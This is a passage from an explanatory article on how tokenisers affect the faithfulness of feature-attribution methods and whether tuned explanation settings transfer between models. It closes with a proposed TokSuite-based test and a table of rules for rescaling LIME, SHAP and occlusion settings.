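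However, the transplant changed more than how the text is split. XLM-R stores 768 numbers for each of its roughly 250,000 tokens, which accounts for about 192 million of its 278 million parameters. The French vocabulary needs only about 38 million, so the adapted model is less than half the size of the original. Zhao and Aletras also found lower faithfulness in larger models. They tested the transplant in only one direction and one language. Giving XLM-R's tokeniser to the French RoBERTa would have shown whether the scores fall again.

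Part of the gap may also come from how they measured it. Their scores remove or keep 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, which can leave pieces of words behind. Sufficiency differed between multilingual and Spanish BERT by 0.236 when they kept 10% of the tokens, but by only 0.027 when they kept 50%. The soft scores, which alter every token in proportion to its attribution, hardly differed between multilingual and single-language models. This is consistent with the cut-off contributing to the gap, though the soft scores also have faults.

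Together, the results make it likely that the tokeniser and its embeddings cause a large part of the French XLM-R gap. They don't show whether tuned settings transfer, because Zhao and Aletras did not tune the attribution methods on one model and then test them on another.

*ICE* (2026) warns against using the number of tokens as a general explanation for faithfulness scores. With gradient attributions, GPT-2 scored 66% in Hindi, where its tokeniser expands the text by a factor of 8.1, but only 15.8% in French, where the factor is 1.8. Filling gaps with retrieved text instead of deleting words raised GPT-2's Hindi score from 65.4% to 68.8% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1%.

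### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

A cleaner experiment needs models trained from scratch that differ only in their tokenisers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released fourteen such models in *TokSuite*, all with the same architecture, training data, training budget and initialisation. The accompanying benchmark tests how well the models perform on altered text in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

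TokSuite measures the models' answers, not explanation quality. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tuned an explanation method on one model and tested the settings on another that differs only in its tokeniser. The claim that tokeniser differences prevent settings from transferring therefore rests on arithmetic and on the indirect evidence from 2024.

A user also cannot assume that one statistic, such as tokens per word, captures everything that matters about a tokeniser. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, examined 159 language models in nine languages and found no tokeniser measure that consistently predicted how well the models did their tasks. Explanation quality is a different outcome, but there is little reason to expect it to be easier to predict.

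### A test that isolates the tokeniser

The TokSuite models make a direct test possible:

1. Choose several TokSuite models with different tokenisers. As a comparison, choose models that share a tokeniser but differ in design or size.
2. Divide the texts into words with one fixed rule that doesn't depend on any model.
3. Include a language that one tokeniser splits heavily and another doesn't. Turkish is a good candidate because it has spaces between words, while Chinese would need a separate program to find the words.
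4. Explain and remove whole words on every model, with the same kind of replacement.
5. Tune the explanation method on each model twice, once with settings in tokens and once with settings in words.
6. Copy each winning configuration to the other models and measure the transfer regret on new texts, after normalising the scores for each model.
7. Tune each model again on different validation texts to measure how much regret comes from the search alone.

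Tokenisers also split the output differently. If one has a single token for "excellent" and another starts the word with "ex", the probabilities of the first token are not comparable, because "ex" also begins "exciting". It is better to use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

Suppose the test gives these average regrets:

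| Comparison | Settings in tokens | Settings in words |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, tuned again | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Same tokeniser, different design | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Different tokeniser, same design, English | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Different tokeniser, same design, Turkish | 0.060 | 0.025 |

In Turkish, changing the tokeniser adds 0.050 to the regret from the search. Counting in words instead of tokens removes 0.035 of that, so most of the added regret came from the unit used for the setting. The remaining 0.015 must have another source, such as what the models learned from different pieces of words. In English, the tokeniser matters less than the design. The Turkish figures are higher than the English ones, which is consistent with the number of tokens per word being a cause.

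### Which settings can be rescaled

A rule is enough to convert a setting between tokenisers when only the number of units changes, but not when the setting also depends on the embeddings or on how the model reacts when a unit is replaced.

| Setting | When the tokeniser changes |
|---|---|
| Occlusion window and step | Express in words |
| Number of LIME or SHAP samples | Keep the number per unit, then check that the attributions have settled |
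| Amount of text that the score removes | Use the same share of whole words |
| LIME width, cosine distance on present and absent units | Keep |
| LIME width, Euclidean distance on present and absent units | Multiply by the square root of the ratio of units |
| Steps in integrated gradients | Keep, then check the sum of the attributions |
| LIME width, distance between embeddings | Tune again |
| Noise added to embeddings, epsilon in LRP | Tune again |
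| Replacement for removed words | Tune again, with the score's own replacement fixed |

Users should choose the rule for combining token attributions into word scores before tuning, based on whether the method's attributions are additive. If the rule is tuned too, the search could raise plausibility by picking whichever rule favours the long words that readers tend to mark.

Counting in words works best within one language. The Turkish word "evlerinizden" means "from your houses", so a window of three words can hide far more content in Turkish than in English. A user who changes the language as well as the tokeniser should tune the window again, even if it is measured in words.
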